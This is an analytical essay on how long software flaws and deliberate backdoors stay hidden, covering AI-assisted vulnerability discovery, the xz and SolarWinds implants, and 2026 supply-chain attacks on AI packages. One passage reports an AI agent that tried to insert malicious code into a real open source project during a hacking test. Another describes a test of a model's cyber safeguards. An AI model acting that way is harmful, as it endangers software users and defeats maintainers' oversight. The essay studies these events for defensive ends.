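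*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND report by Ablon and Bogart, used rare data from a private group of researchers. The data covered more than 200 flaws that the group had found or bought since 2002 and for which it had working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to attack. Ablon and Bogart checked how many had since become public and found that, on average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after the group discovered it. A quarter stayed secret for less than a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. All of the flaws had existed for some time before the group discovered them, so they were hidden for longer in total.

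| | Found by someone else within 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, private collection | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 20.2% | 21.9% |

Most of the gap probably comes from the flaws each study started with. Herr and colleagues used flaws that had already been reported to the developers. Many people hunt for such flaws, often with the same tools and for the same rewards. Some of the pairs may also not be independent, because researchers who see a colleague find one flaw in a program tend to look for more there. RAND used flaws that a skilled team had chosen for use in attacks. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such teams look for different flaws and use different techniques, since reading code by hand often turns up flaws that fuzzing misses.

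Both figures have weaknesses. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only if it arrived before the fix became public, and open source projects may publish a fix within a week. They found two rediscoveries among 57 OpenSSL flaws. Heartbleed was not one of them, because the project's records credit only Mehta. RAND had reliable dates for only 127 flaws, all from one group. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often secret flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy mainly want to know how often a rival agency also finds them and keeps them secret.

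In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, an exploit seller at the company Exodus, disputed the 6.9-year average, saying it was closer to one year and the maximum was three. The two claims may be compatible. In RAND's own data, flaws that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, so flaws that circulate on the market may be the ones that other people find sooner.

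RAND's figures are the better guide to how long someone could secretly use a flaw like Heartbleed. An agency that had found it in spring 2012 would have had good reason to expect to use it for another two years, and the flaw's severity wouldn't necessarily have shortened that time. The bug-reporting company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 17 percent of its most severe flaws, compared with 28 and 26 percent in the next two severity categories.

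Rediscovery also helps estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two people search the same program independently and each finds 100 flaws. If 50 of them are the same, each person has found about half of the flaws, so the program contains around 200. If only five are the same, it contains around 2,000. This assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which they aren't, so the method usually underestimates the total.

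Ablon and Bogart write that the small overlap they found could mean that flaws are dense, very hard to find, or both. If they are dense, fixing one gives little protection, because an attacker can use another. In 2017 nobody could tell which explanation was right.

### What Claude Mythos found in old code

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that can find software flaws and write exploits for them. Anthropic said that in a few weeks of use the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had found nearly all of them without human steering. Many were ten or twenty years old, Anthropic wrote, and the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

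A company has an interest in publishing impressive numbers about its own product, so it matters who checked them. The best evidence is from May, when the model had listed 23,019 possible flaws in open source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had examined 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4 percent) as high or critical.

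Anthropic projected from these rates that the full list contained nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection assumes the firms examined a typical sample, so the true number is lower if they began with the most convincing reports. The 1,094 confirmed flaws don't depend on that assumption.

Much larger numbers came later from Project Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic gave the model to organisations that secure critical software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October that these partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic expected the true total to be at least five times higher. The flaws were in the partners' own systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso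 ai modelli più potenti* adds that the figures came from only 33 organisations. Outsiders can do little to check a survey like this, so its figures deserve much less weight than the 1,094.

Schneier (2026) was glad that somebody was finding the flaws but thought there was "something fishy about the data" (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). He objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. That is a fair complaint about the totals, but readers don't have to take Anthropic's word for the flaws that maintainers have confirmed and fixed.

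Even on a cautious reading, this is strong evidence that flaws are dense. Within two months, one model and a few reviewing firms found over a thousand serious flaws in open source code that anyone could have inspected. Many must already have been there when Heartbleed and Log4Shell sent researchers looking for more mistakes. Past vigilance therefore missed a great deal, in well-reviewed projects as well as neglected ones. (These were searches for accidental mistakes, so the totals are no guide to the number of deliberate implants.)

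The same results are good news for the future if somebody fixes the flaws. A flaw that defenders know about is less dangerous than one that only an attacker might know about, and some of these went unreported for decades.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

So far, only a small share of the reported flaws has been fixed. According to a post on the mailing-list site Openwall (2026), Anthropic's public ledger showed on 22 May that the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open source projects and knew of 97 that had been fixed. The security company VulnCheck has followed the ledger since then, most recently in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The latest totals are in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

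| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic had found or reported | Fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects | 97 | Openwall |
| September | 26,153 findings, of which 9.8 percent had reached a maintainer | 202 | VulnCheck |
| 9 November | 37,966 findings, of which 19.4 percent were public | 217 | VulnCheck |
| 30 November | 5,087 flaws in 680 projects | 629 | EconoTimes |

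Fixes are more fairly compared with the flaws reported to maintainers than with everything Anthropic found, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. Of the reported flaws, 6 percent had been fixed in May and about 8 percent in September. The share was 12 percent at the end of November, if the 5,087 flaws had been reported to maintainers, as those in the similar May figure had. VulnCheck's much lower count, 217 fixes out of 37,966, includes findings that maintainers hadn't received. In September, Anthropic had passed on fewer than a tenth of its findings.

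The number of fixes jumped from 217 to 629 in three weeks, which is odd because VulnCheck had counted only 15 new ones since September. The ledger had probably fallen behind, or the two counts used different rules. Either is more likely than maintainers suddenly speeding up, and either would support Schneier's complaint about the data.

The delay has two causes. Anthropic has people check a flaw before reporting it, and the company says this step limits the pace. The maintainers then have to write and test a fix. Several told Anthropic they had very little capacity left, and some asked it to slow down, according to a passage from the company's May update quoted by longform.social. They were already dealing with many poor bug reports that other people had generated with AI.

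Sending reports without verifying them first leaves that work to the maintainers. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to projects that asked for them, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 such reports did not describe vulnerabilities. At most 44 percent were therefore real, compared with 91 percent of the serious-looking findings that the outside firms examined in May. One project's 34 reports are a small sample, but each wrong report still takes up a maintainer's time.

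Organisations with paid staff have done much better at fixing flaws. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Punto Informatico puts the number of patches released through Glasswing by October at more than 9,300. An "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable with the 629. But the large contrast fits what the Cyber Safety Review Board found about Log4j's volunteers. AI has made flaws easier to find, but there are still few people to repair the shared components that everyone depends on.

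### Whether attackers gain more

Attackers can use similar models. Anthropic restricts what its models will do for customers it hasn't vetted, and Help Net Security describes a test of those restrictions on Claude Opus 5.5, a model anyone can buy. In five attempts at each of ten simulated attacks, the safeguards for ordinary customers blocked all 50 at the first request, but the model completed 34 under the restrictions for approved attack-testing teams. Defenders therefore keep their advantage only as long as the safeguards work and no other developer offers an equally capable model without them.

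AI can also shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. This time was already short for simple flaws. Attempts to exploit Heartbleed and Log4Shell both began within a day. Harder flaws used to leave defenders more time. In RAND's data, skilled people took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had found into a working exploit, and one exploit in ten took more than 90 days. Claude Mythos Preview wrote many of its exploits without human help. If other models can do this cheaply, defenders may have to treat many more flaws as urgently as they treated Log4Shell.

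Every published fix adds to this pressure because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, as someone may have done with Log4Shell. Thousands of fixes therefore give attackers thousands of chances to exploit a flaw before everyone has installed the update, and some people were slow to update after Heartbleed.

Anthropic also plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws in January 2027. If this means publishing details after 30 days whether or not a fix exists, some small projects' flaws will become public before their maintainers can fix them. The argument for a deadline is that without one, maintainers and their corporate users may leave a known flaw unfixed for years.

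The damage so far is small. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. As with Heartbleed, some attacks may have gone unnoticed. Most of the findings remain secret, so attackers haven't yet had the chance to use the details.

New code also works against a fall in the number of flaws. Programmers use language models to write software as well as to check it, and more code means more places for mistakes. If Alexopoulos and colleagues are right that programmers were already adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them, AI-assisted search has to find flaws faster than AI-assisted writing adds them before the total falls. Developers could keep most new flaws from reaching users by running a good search before each release, but someone has to pay for the search and deal with the results.

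### A Heartbleed released today

A rough calculation shows how much faster flaws would have to be found for a new Heartbleed to be unlikely to stay hidden for two years. It uses the average lifetimes from Alexopoulos and colleagues and assumes that flaws disappear at a steady rate. That assumption fits OpenSSL less well than most projects, so the last column is only approximate.

| Speed of discovery, compared with the past | Chance that an average flaw lasts two years | Chance that an OpenSSL flaw lasts two years |
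|---|---|---|
| The same | 61% | 76% |
| Twice as fast | 38% | 57% |
| Five times as fast | 9% | 25% |
| Ten times as fast | Under 1% | 6% |

Nobody knows which row applies now. We can't tell how many flaws a model misses from the number it finds. A seeding test would measure the misses directly. Someone would plant known flaws in a copy of OpenSSL, and testers would count how many of them the model finds.

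AI-assisted search would probably find a flaw like Heartbleed much sooner, because it was a plain mistake of a familiar kind and OpenSSL is an obvious target for anyone with a capable model. A model can also reread all of the code after every change, which no volunteer would do. A fivefold to tenfold increase in the discovery rate seems a reasonable guess. That would give such a flaw a 6 to 25 percent chance of lasting two years, and it would most likely be found within months.

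Log4Shell is harder to judge because the code did what its developers intended. But a model given both the code and the conference talks on JNDI could plausibly find the connection that people missed.

The prospects are much worse for the same mistake in an obscure library with one tired maintainer. A model might find it in the first week, but the report could wait for months behind dozens of others, some of them wrong. An attacker with a similar model could find it too, and could exploit it without waiting for the maintainer.

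## How many deliberate implants in ordinary software may have gone unnoticed?

AI-assisted search has found thousands of accidental flaws, but nobody has a comparable count of implants. Schneier finds it impossible to believe that the xz operation was the only one of its kind. Estimating how many others there might be takes only simple algebra, but it depends on one quantity that nobody has measured.

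### What one known case can show

Suppose N implants of some kind exist, and each has the same detection probability, p, which is the chance that somebody has found it and made it public by now. People should then know of about pN implants. If they know of k, then N is about k/p, and the number nobody has found is about k/p − k, or k(1 − p)/p.

With xz as the only known case, the estimate is one undiscovered implant if each implant has a 50 percent chance of being found, nine if the chance is 10 percent and 19 if it is 5 percent.

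With different luck in 2024, there could easily be no known case, or perhaps two. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, an average of 0.025 finds would give only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing one or more, and an average of 5.6 would give only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing one or none. Any average between those limits is compatible with a single find. Multiplying both limits by (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance that an implant is found, gives a range for the number unfound.

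| Detection probability (p) | Simple estimate of unfound implants | Range for the expected number unfound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.2 to 50 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.5 to 106 |

We can't work out from xz alone how common implants are, including those nobody has found. Two people can agree on every fact about xz and still differ nineteenfold in their estimates of unnoticed implants, because one thinks defenders find half of all implants and the other thinks they find one in 20. A better estimate has to come from evidence about the share of implants that defenders find.

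### Implants that people found

Other known implants offer some evidence. Most of the dates below come from statements by the affected companies and projects.

| Component | How the implant got in | Hidden time | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, 2003 | An intruder altered a copy of the source code | About a day; never released | The change had no matching record in the main repository |
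| UnrealIRCd (chat server), 2009 | An intruder replaced the download file | About 7 months | The project noticed that the file was not its own |
| ProFTPD, 2010, and vsFTPd, 2011 (file-transfer servers) | Intruders replaced the release packages | Several days each | Manual inspection and chance |
| Juniper ScreenOS (firewall software), 2012 | Someone added unauthorised code | More than 3 years | Juniper reviewed its own code |
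| Webmin (server administration tool), 2018 | An intruder altered a file on the build server | More than a year | A researcher published it as an ordinary flaw |
| event-stream (JavaScript library), 2018 | A new maintainer added a malicious dependency | About 6 weeks | A user followed up an odd warning message |
| SolarWinds Orion (network management), 2020 | Intruders altered the program during its build | About 8½ months | The security firm FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network |
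| PHP (web programming language), 2021 | An intruder added code through the project's server | Never released | Developers saw the changes |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | A trusted maintainer added it | 33 days | Freund investigated processor use |

The list is incomplete. It leaves out the Ukrainian accounting software that delivered NotPetya, and in early 2026 the project behind the text editor Notepad++ gave details of an attack in which state-backed hackers had replaced the editor's program files with infected ones.

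Eight of the implants in the table reached users in a release, and four of those stayed hidden for more than six months. The SolarWinds implant did the most harm and came closer to catastrophe than anything known to have followed from xz. About 18,000 customers downloaded the altered version of Orion, and the attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

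The event-stream case most closely resembles xz. The library's original author no longer used it and handed it to a volunteer who had offered to maintain it. The volunteer added a second library, and a later version of that library contained code to steal bitcoin from users of a particular wallet. As with xz, the attacker's carelessness led to the discovery. The hidden code used an outdated function, which made other people's programs print a warning.

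*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) attributes the discovery of the PHP, ProFTPD, vsFTPd and xz implants to manual inspection and chance. The table gives much the same impression, since Juniper's implant is the only one in it that was found because the component's owners reviewed code they had already shipped.

### Why the hidden times look short

The table, like the study of accidental flaws, includes only cases that somebody found, so it contains too many implants that were easy to find. A hidden time of a few weeks or months therefore doesn't show that defenders usually catch implants quickly.

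Suppose attackers planted 20 implants at a steady rate over the past ten years. Ten were clumsy and ten were clean, and the average time to discovery is two months for the clumsy ones and 20 years for the clean ones. If people find each type at its own steady rate, they would by now have found nearly all the clumsy implants and about two of the clean ones. The public record would show 12 implants, ten of them found within months. The two clean ones would have been hidden for only about three years on average, because none of the implants was planted more than ten years ago. Someone reading this record would think the defences worked well, even though eight of the 20 implants were still undiscovered.

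Whether an implant is found also depends on how its owners behave. FireEye found the SolarWinds implant because the attackers had used it to break into FireEye and steal its tools. If they had left security companies alone, they might have kept it much longer. They had also removed their code from SolarWinds' build servers in June 2020, six months before the discovery, so later versions of Orion were clean. Some implants have probably been added and later removed without ever being found, and they belong in the count of unnoticed implants even though they no longer threaten anyone.

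### The searches made after xz

Freund's warning prompted some people to look for more implants. *Update on the distro-backdoor-scanner effort* (Leininger, 2024) describes the broadest search on record. Hank Leininger and Sam James, a Gentoo developer, thought the xz toolkit was too polished to be a first draft, so they searched other software for earlier versions of it.

They unpacked about 79,000 packages from four families of Linux distributions and looked for traces of the xz attackers' methods, such as similar loading scripts and unusual combinations of commands. Many packages contain the same software, so they cover fewer separate projects. They could explain every match outside xz as a false alarm.

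The researchers also examined about 50,000 build scripts of the kind the xz attackers altered. About 5,000 didn't match any known original, which was too many to read. The attackers had given their script an unusually high serial number, apparently so that a routine update wouldn't overwrite it. Two other scripts had similar jumps in serial number, and both seemed harmless.

Other people made narrower checks. A participant in a Python forum discussion, *CPython, PyPI, and many Python packages are not affected*, queried the main public store of Python packages for the two backdoored versions of xz and found none. That search could find only copies of the known implant. Binarly scanned nearly 15 terabytes of Docker images for several kinds of tampering, including the function-switching trick that Tan and Jansen had introduced. This is a better test because it looks for a technique rather than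 one attacker's files. It found the old copies of the xz backdoor in Debian images.

How much these results should lower the estimate depends on how likely the search was to catch an implant. If it would catch each remaining implant with probability s, and the implants are independent, finding nothing multiplies the expected number left by 1 − s. An estimate of nine implants would fall to 1.8 if s were 80 percent, but only to about 8.6 if s were 5 percent.

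Leininger and James's scan was probably closer to 5 percent. In *Re*, a reply on the same mailing list, Bachmeyer (2024) pointed out that the attackers had built the loading scripts specifically for xz, where compressed test files are normal. An implant in another kind of program would need a different disguise, and no scanner could plausibly have found the hidden code itself. He called the chance that text patterns from xz would reveal another implant "tiny", though he doubted that there were more to find.

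The organisers also acknowledged gaps in the search. They had only spot-checked the differences between altered and original scripts, and Leininger later added that they had so far analysed scripts only on Gentoo. They had planned but not yet done a systematic comparison of every release archive with its repository, which would have exposed the altered xz script.

Vu, Dunlap and colleagues interviewed people from Linux distributions for *Panic at the Distro* and found that most distributions don't proactively scan their packages for malware. One likely reason is that the available scanners mostly produce false alarms, as the researchers found when they tested them on a collection of malicious Linux packages.

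### Other attempts to take over projects

Failed attempts can also help us judge how common xz-like operations are. In April 2024, Ginn and Arasaratnam's *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* reported a "credible" attempt to take over a popular JavaScript project hosted by the OpenJS Foundation. The foundation had received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders asked for urgent action against critical vulnerabilities without describing any, and asked to be made maintainers despite having done little work on the project. The foundation refused. Its staff recognised a similar pattern at two other JavaScript projects that it doesn't host, and alerted those projects' leaders and CISA.

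This is some evidence that xz was not unique, but it is weaker than the headlines suggested. Nobody found malicious code in these cases, and pushy strangers sometimes want control of a project for ordinary reasons. The OpenJS attempt was also crude. The people who sent the emails asked for access almost at once, whereas Jia Tan sent useful patches for months before anyone pressed Collin to give Tan more responsibility. Counting clumsy attempts can show that attackers are interested in this route, but not how many careful attempts succeeded.

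The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an AI agent that tried to get malicious code into a real open source project during a test of its hacking abilities. The project's maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

A careful operation leaves little to find until it is nearly complete. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined the 1,020 commits, 307 mailing-list messages and 2,944 GitHub events in the xz record. Tan mostly contributed code in 2022, then mostly did maintenance in 2023, such as handling translations and the automated tests. The malicious work began only in early 2024, so even a perfect reviewer would have found little in xz's code before then.

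Going two years after xz without finding a similar backdoor is not very reassuring. Tan took almost 28 months to go from a first patch to a backdoored release. Anyone who started a similar operation on the day of Freund's warning and worked as fast would not have been ready to release a backdoor until late July 2026. Przymus and Durieux also expect automation to make such operations take less work, which would let one group run several at once.

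A group that had failed with xz would also have had plenty of other projects to try. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu used XZ Utils, and many other small libraries would be similarly useful to attackers. In *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026) rated 66 of Debian's most important packages for the weaknesses that the xz attackers had exploited. They judged 35 to be at high risk because newcomers could gain control too easily, and 23 because the test files included data that reviewers can't read. The ratings are partly relative, so a project can score badly just for being worse than other projects, and the researchers didn't look for actual implants.

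### Whether AI-assisted searches found any implants

AI models have now examined far more code than Leininger and James could read. An automated system called NOVA searched 3,915 open source projects in two months and reported 14,090 flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). In October 2026, researchers using OpenAI's technology announced serious flaws in PHP that had been there for decades, according to KVPR's *Hacking attempts rise after flaws found in program* (2026).

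These searches don't seem to have exposed a deliberate implant in any established project, but it is hard to be sure because Unit 42, which built NOVA, has not named any affected projects, and Anthropic has kept most of its findings secret until maintainers can fix them. Somebody would probably have announced an obvious implant, because it would be a remarkable story, but one that looked like a mistake could already be among the findings.

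Such disguises are an old technique. The intruder who altered the Linux code in 2003 added two lines that looked like a check for an invalid request. One line contained a single equals sign where a comparison needs two, so it made the user the administrator instead of checking whether the user was one. Programmers often make this mistake by accident. If the lines had come from a known developer through the normal process, a reviewer who spotted the problem would most likely have corrected it without suspecting sabotage.

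The researcher who found the implant in Webmin presented it at a conference in August 2019 as an ordinary vulnerability. Webmin's developers realised that someone had planted it only when they compared the released file with their own source code. If the intruder had also altered the source code, the implant might still be taken for a careless mistake.

Even a thorough investigation can fail to show whether a change was meant to do harm, as Lins and colleagues found with Tan's 2021 change to another compression project. Przymus and Durieux are similarly unsure whether the patches from "Hans Jansen", which the backdoor relied on, were part of the plot or genuine improvements. If experts can't determine intent in the most closely studied implant in open source, nobody will determine it for thousands of flaws in a model's output.

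If one in a thousand of NOVA's findings was deliberate, 14 implants would have been counted as accidents. A fix still removes a disguised implant even if nobody recognises it. Its maker would lose access, and the public would never hear about it. The number of implants exposed therefore understates the number removed.

An attacker has to choose between an implant they can deny and one that only they can use. If the implant is disguised as a mistake, its maker can deny intent, but anyone else who finds it can use it, and tools that look for mistakes may find it. An implant locked to one private key, like the one in xz, is useless to rivals and may not look like a flaw to a bug-finding tool, but anyone who examines it closely will see that it was deliberate. AI-assisted bug hunting should therefore raise p, the chance of detection, considerably for disguised implants and much less for locked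 ones.

AI tools do find many simpler malicious packages. SC Media's *BSides SF* (2025) reports a talk in which the security company Aikido said it had found 611 malicious projects in npm, the main store of JavaScript packages, in March 2025, while it was adopting AI methods to look for them. ITPro's *The open source ecosystem is booming thanks to AI* (2026) reports that Sonatype counted 454,648 malicious open source packages for 2025 and 1.23 million in total. Most such packages are new uploads by strangers who hope someone will install them by mistake, and few systems ever depend on them. Adding them to k would make the formula useless, because defenders' success with throwaway packages, including most malicious releases of AI packages, is almost no evidence about p for an implant in something like xz.

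### Planting implants to see who notices

A seeding test that planted deliberate implants instead of accidental flaws would measure p directly. Software engineers have used seeding for accidental mistakes since the 1970s. If testers find 15 of 20 planted mistakes, they have probably found about three quarters of the real ones too, provided the two kinds are equally hard to find.

The best-known attempt to test live reviewers with deliberately bad code went badly. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent patches to the Linux kernel's developers under false names. Each of these "hypocrite commits", as they called them, fixed a small problem while introducing a condition that could become a security flaw. By their account, they sent three bad patches and stopped each one before it could enter the code.

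The researchers presented the experiment as proof that such patches could get past reviewers. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board disagreed, concluding that the developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. Because the researchers stopped the patches themselves, we can't know from the test what would have happened next. And even if reviewers did catch all three, by the usual one-in-twenty standard that would only show that they catch at least 37 percent of such patches.

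The kernel's developers were furious when they made the connection in April 2021. They had been experimented on without their consent, and some had spent unpaid time reviewing patches that the researchers knew were bad. The university's ethics board had decided that the work was not research on human beings, which many people found hard to understand, since the experiment tested how human reviewers behaved. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel developers, banned contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

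The cleanup produced better data than the experiment. Linux developers reviewed 435 earlier contributions from the university, nearly all of them made in good faith, and found 39 that still needed correcting. Reviewers of one of the most closely watched projects in the world had accepted dozens of faulty patches from people who weren't trying to fool them. Deliberately planted flaws should get past review at least as often, and most projects have far fewer reviewers than Linux.

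Testing software tools raises fewer ethical problems, because nobody has to deceive a volunteer. For *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (2026), Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues planted backdoors in four open source network programs and asked AI models to find them in the compiled versions, without the source code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49 percent of them, although the backdoors were fairly simple and the researchers thought a skilled human analyst could spot them relatively easily.

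One failure resembles what happened at Fedora, where people accepted Tan's explanation of the valgrind errors. The researchers had changed a network server so that it would run any command hidden in a certain kind of message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact function and identified that it ran commands, but treated this as probably a normal feature of the program and did not check where the commands came from.

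False alarms were the larger problem. Across the models tested, 28 percent of checks on clean programs wrongly flagged a backdoor. At that rate, a scan of Leininger and James's 79,000 packages would raise about 22,000 false alarms. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a rate below 0.001 percent, which would mean less than one false alarm in the same scan.

The later ranking in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* covers 26 models. The best score is still 49 percent, but one OpenAI model found 46 percent with no false alarms. This is an improvement, although 33 tasks are too few to show that a false-alarm rate is low enough for searching thousands of programs. The top-scoring models were released by February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview did so well at finding accidental flaws, so newer models would probably do better.

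Comparing a new version of a program with the old one makes backdoors much easier to find. Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool called Lily that feeds the same odd inputs to both versions and reports behaviour that is new and unusual for the program. In tests with 13 backdoors, some real and some made up for research, it caught 90 percent when they arrived in single changes and 83 percent in full releases. It raised false alarms on only 0.2 percent of safe changes and 4.3 percent of safe releases.

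Those figures, though impressive, don't give a value of p for the past. Lily checks only what changes after a project starts using it, so it would not detect an implant that was already there. It also detects an implant only if one of its random inputs triggers it, and random inputs won't include an attacker's private key. The researchers say Lily would probably have prevented the PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd incidents, but they don't list xz.

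*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could detect the xz backdoor from summaries of the differences between the compiled library in version 5.6.0 and an older one. GPT-5 correctly classified the new version as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified it as harmless from its own summaries, although they contained enough evidence for GPT-5 to reach the right answer. GPT-5 may have learned about the xz backdoor in training, which would make this test easier than detecting a new implant.

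A seeding test of the whole system would need to include people. A project's leaders could agree to it in advance, and one of them could know which changes were planted and block them from any release. Companies test their staff with fake phishing emails on similar terms. The estimate would still be rough. If reviewers found two of 20 planted implants, the detection rate p for that project would be about 10 percent, with a 95 percent range from 1 to 32 percent. For one known implant, that range implies between two and 80 unfound ones. The result would also be too optimistic if the testers were worse at hiding implants than an intelligence agency.

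### A rough estimate

Without such a test, the best available approach is to estimate p from guesses about how long implants stay hidden. The eight released implants in the table date from 2009 onwards, a period of about 17 years. If implants appeared at a steady rate over W years, and people find them at a steady rate so that they stay hidden for T years on average, then p = 1 − (T/W)(1 − e^(−W/T)).

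| Average hidden time | Detection probability (p) | Unfound implants for eight known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 94% | 0.5 |
| 4.1 years, as for accidental flaws | 76% | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 52% | 7 |
| 20 years | 33% | 17 |
| 50 years | 15% | 45 |

The second row uses the average lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for accidental flaws. That is probably too short for implants, which are hidden on purpose. But an implant is useful only when it does something, and every use gives defenders a chance to notice it. An average lifetime of 10 to 20 years seems a reasonable guess for a mixture of clumsy and careful implants. It gives between seven and 17 unfound implants, or between three and 33 after allowing for chance in the count of eight.

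The true number could be higher because the table omits some known cases and people have probably mistaken some implants for accidents. Fewer are still in use, since updates will have removed some. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than a few to a few dozen, though a hundred is possible.

The table lists two known takeovers by a trusted newcomer, event-stream and xz. The same guesses imply about two to four more that haven't been found. If the expected number is two, there is roughly a 15 percent chance that there are none, so Schneier is probably right that other backdoors like xz remain undiscovered.

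## How quickly are implants in AI software packages caught?

Four of the eight known implants that reached a release of ordinary software stayed hidden for more than six months. When attackers tampered with popular AI packages in 2026, people usually noticed within an hour or so. But most of those attackers wanted passwords and access keys, and their code began stealing them as soon as someone installed it, which made it much easier to catch than a backdoor like the one in xz.

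AI systems share plenty of ordinary software besides models. Developers use libraries to train models or to send requests to a company's model over the internet. Agent frameworks supply parts for programs in which a model uses tools and works through a task on its own. A gateway passes requests from a company's programs to whichever model the company chooses. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, connects to more than 100 language model providers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026).

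A gateway such as LiteLLM is a good target for thieves because it needs an access key for every provider it connects to, and it may run beside a company's cloud logins and database passwords. Many developers also have LiteLLM on their machines without having chosen it, because other packages depend on it. Daniel Hnyk found 2,337 such packages, and 88 percent of them had no version rule that would have kept out a malicious new release (reported in Willison, 2026).

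### Releases that lasted minutes or hours

Developers download most of these packages from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, or from npm. These are the best-documented attacks of 2026:

| Package | Released | Hidden time | Time to removal | Finder | Downloads of the bad release | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 24 March | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min | FutureSearch, after a machine crashed | Over 119,000 | Stolen secrets linked to 2,488 corporate domains |
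| Tensorlake kit | 8 October | About 11 min | 11 min or more | Security researchers | About 13 | No named victims |
| LiteLLM | 21 October | 27 min | 1 h 44 min | Lidor Machluf, Upwind | Perhaps 110,000 | Attackers tested stolen cloud keys within hours |
| agent-framework, first release | 17 November | Under 31 min | 31 min | StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket | About 150 for both releases | Unknown |
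| agent-framework, second release | 17 November | Under 8 min | About 8 min | The same three companies | See above | Unknown |

Only the March download figure is a count. The others are estimates based on each package's usual download rate, and the October estimate also assumes that as many people automatically installed the newest version as in March.

The March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software. A group known as TeamPCP tampered with Trivy and used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, as Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) explains. The group then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI.

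FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes a bug in the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.8. The attackers had put their code in a file that Python runs every time it starts. The code started Python again, which ran the file again, and the processes multiplied until a machine at FutureSearch, which used LiteLLM, crashed. The attackers' own code had exposed them, as happened with the event-stream and xz implants. Callum McMahon reported the attack to PyPI after using Claude to confirm it, according to Willison.

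Accounts differ on how long the March releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes and Hnyk 46, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (April 2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI removed the releases itself and, by its account, nobody reported them until 79 minutes after the upload.

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March, but an attacker got through again in October. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that the malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Docker images containing it remained available until 14:20.

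The attacker who compromised agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, had access to Microsoft's real PyPI account. The attacker still had access after PyPI quarantined the first malicious release, and uploaded a second two minutes later, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* notes that public download figures cover the whole project, so they don't show how many people installed either malicious version.

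Tensorlake sells a service that runs agents and AI-generated code in isolation, where it can do little damage. This did not protect against the attack because the malicious code ran when developers installed Tensorlake's kit on their own machines, outside the isolated area (Mishcon de Reya, *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain*, 2026).

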